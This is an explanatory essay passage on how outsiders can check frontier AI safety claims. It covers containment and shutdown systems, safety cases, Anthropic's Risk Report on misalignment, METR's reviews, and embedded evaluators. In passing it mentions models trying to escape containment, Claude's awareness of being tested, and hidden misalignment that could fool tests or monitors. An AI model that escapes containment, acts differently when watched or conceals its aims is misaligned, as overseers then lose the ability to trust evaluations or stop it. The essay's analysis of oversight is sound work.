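Companies already rely on several kinds of assurance that don't require explaining a model's internal activity. The simplest is to limit what a model can do. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and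 that the system cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Containment is attractive because it doesn't depend on knowing why a model tried to escape. But a company can't sell a model that stays contained. OpenAI therefore reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release, and each time it has to judge how the model will behave.

Testing by outsiders can help with that judgement, though Claude's awareness of tests suggests that such testing has limits. *Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the wider problem of monitorability, or how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence whether it is working as intended. AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well. The alternatives to interpretability are therefore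 immature too.

A company can also collect its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Airlines and nuclear plants use similar arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. The company treats full safety cases as a goal and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation.

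Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, which means AI systems having aims their makers did not intend, makes eight main claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment across most situations is very unlikely. Another is that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. A reader who accepts both figures would put the risk from this source at 0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8%. A reader who thinks a misaligned model could easily have fooled Anthropic's tests might raise the first figure to 15%, which makes the risk 0.15 × (1 − 0.6) = 6%. Both can follow the argument, but to settle their disagreement they would need the evidence behind the 2%, and better interpretability is one of the few things that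 could supply it.

The report's conclusions have become less confident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the report is 186 pages long and raises the estimated risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. The report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who is worried about Claude.

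METR has reviewed the misalignment section too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

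A company can argue without interpretability that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, but that argument stops holding as models improve. Once a model is capable enough, the company has to show that the model won't cause a catastrophe or that somebody would stop it. Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence for both claims inadequate.

### Letting evaluators into the building

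Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. AI companies have since offered evaluators better terms. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would admit METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

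Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

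The objection about independence is weaker than the one about authority, because METR has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. But METR can't make Anthropic act on its findings, whereas a bank supervisor has the legal power to make a bank act.

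Evaluators also can't publish everything they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it shows.

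Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its August report. Those examples made Jurkovic and colleagues think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even someone who read all 186 public pages would have come away with too favourable a view of it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She says companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so outsiders need the evidence more than they need a verdict. Other scientists could then judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that outsiders will still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have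 to trust the evaluators' judgement as well.

### What a distrustful person could check

These kinds of assurance differ a great deal in how much they ask an outsider to take on trust.

| Form of assurance | What an outsider can check | Whom she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read internal activity | The published method, on open models | The company, about its own models |
| Tests of a released model | Most of the results, by repeating the tests | The company, about models it hasn't released |
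| Evaluators inside the company | Published evidence, and whether they report redactions | The evaluators, and the company that lets them in |
| Safety case or risk report | Whether the conclusion follows from the claims | The company, about evidence it withholds |
| Containment and shutdown systems | Very little | The company, or evaluators who have seen them work |

Tests of released models are the best option because anyone with the skill can repeat them. They don't help with models that companies keep internal, such as the one METR could not access after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds would be easy to check by timing it, but only for someone to whom OpenAI gave access.

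Outsiders can check interpretability research more than one might expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so researchers who distrust Anthropic can find out whether the method works. But they can't find out what it reveals about Claude unless Anthropic gives them access to Claude's internal activity, which an embedded evaluator would also need. Interpretability and outside evaluation therefore work better together than either does alone.

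The woman with the food stall won't train an autoencoder or read a risk report. She could only rely on someone who had done so and whom she had reason to believe. A government regulator would have the authority that METR lacks, but she distrusts officials, so giving one of them access to the laboratory may not reassure her.

A distrustful citizen might pay more attention to someone eager to find fault, like the railroads that challenged the Army Corps of Engineers, or to an outsider like Civio, which found the errors in Spain's electricity discount. Most evaluators of advanced AI today work by invitation. The outsiders with the strongest motive and enough expertise to find fault with an AI company are probably its competitors, and Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to keep it from competitors.
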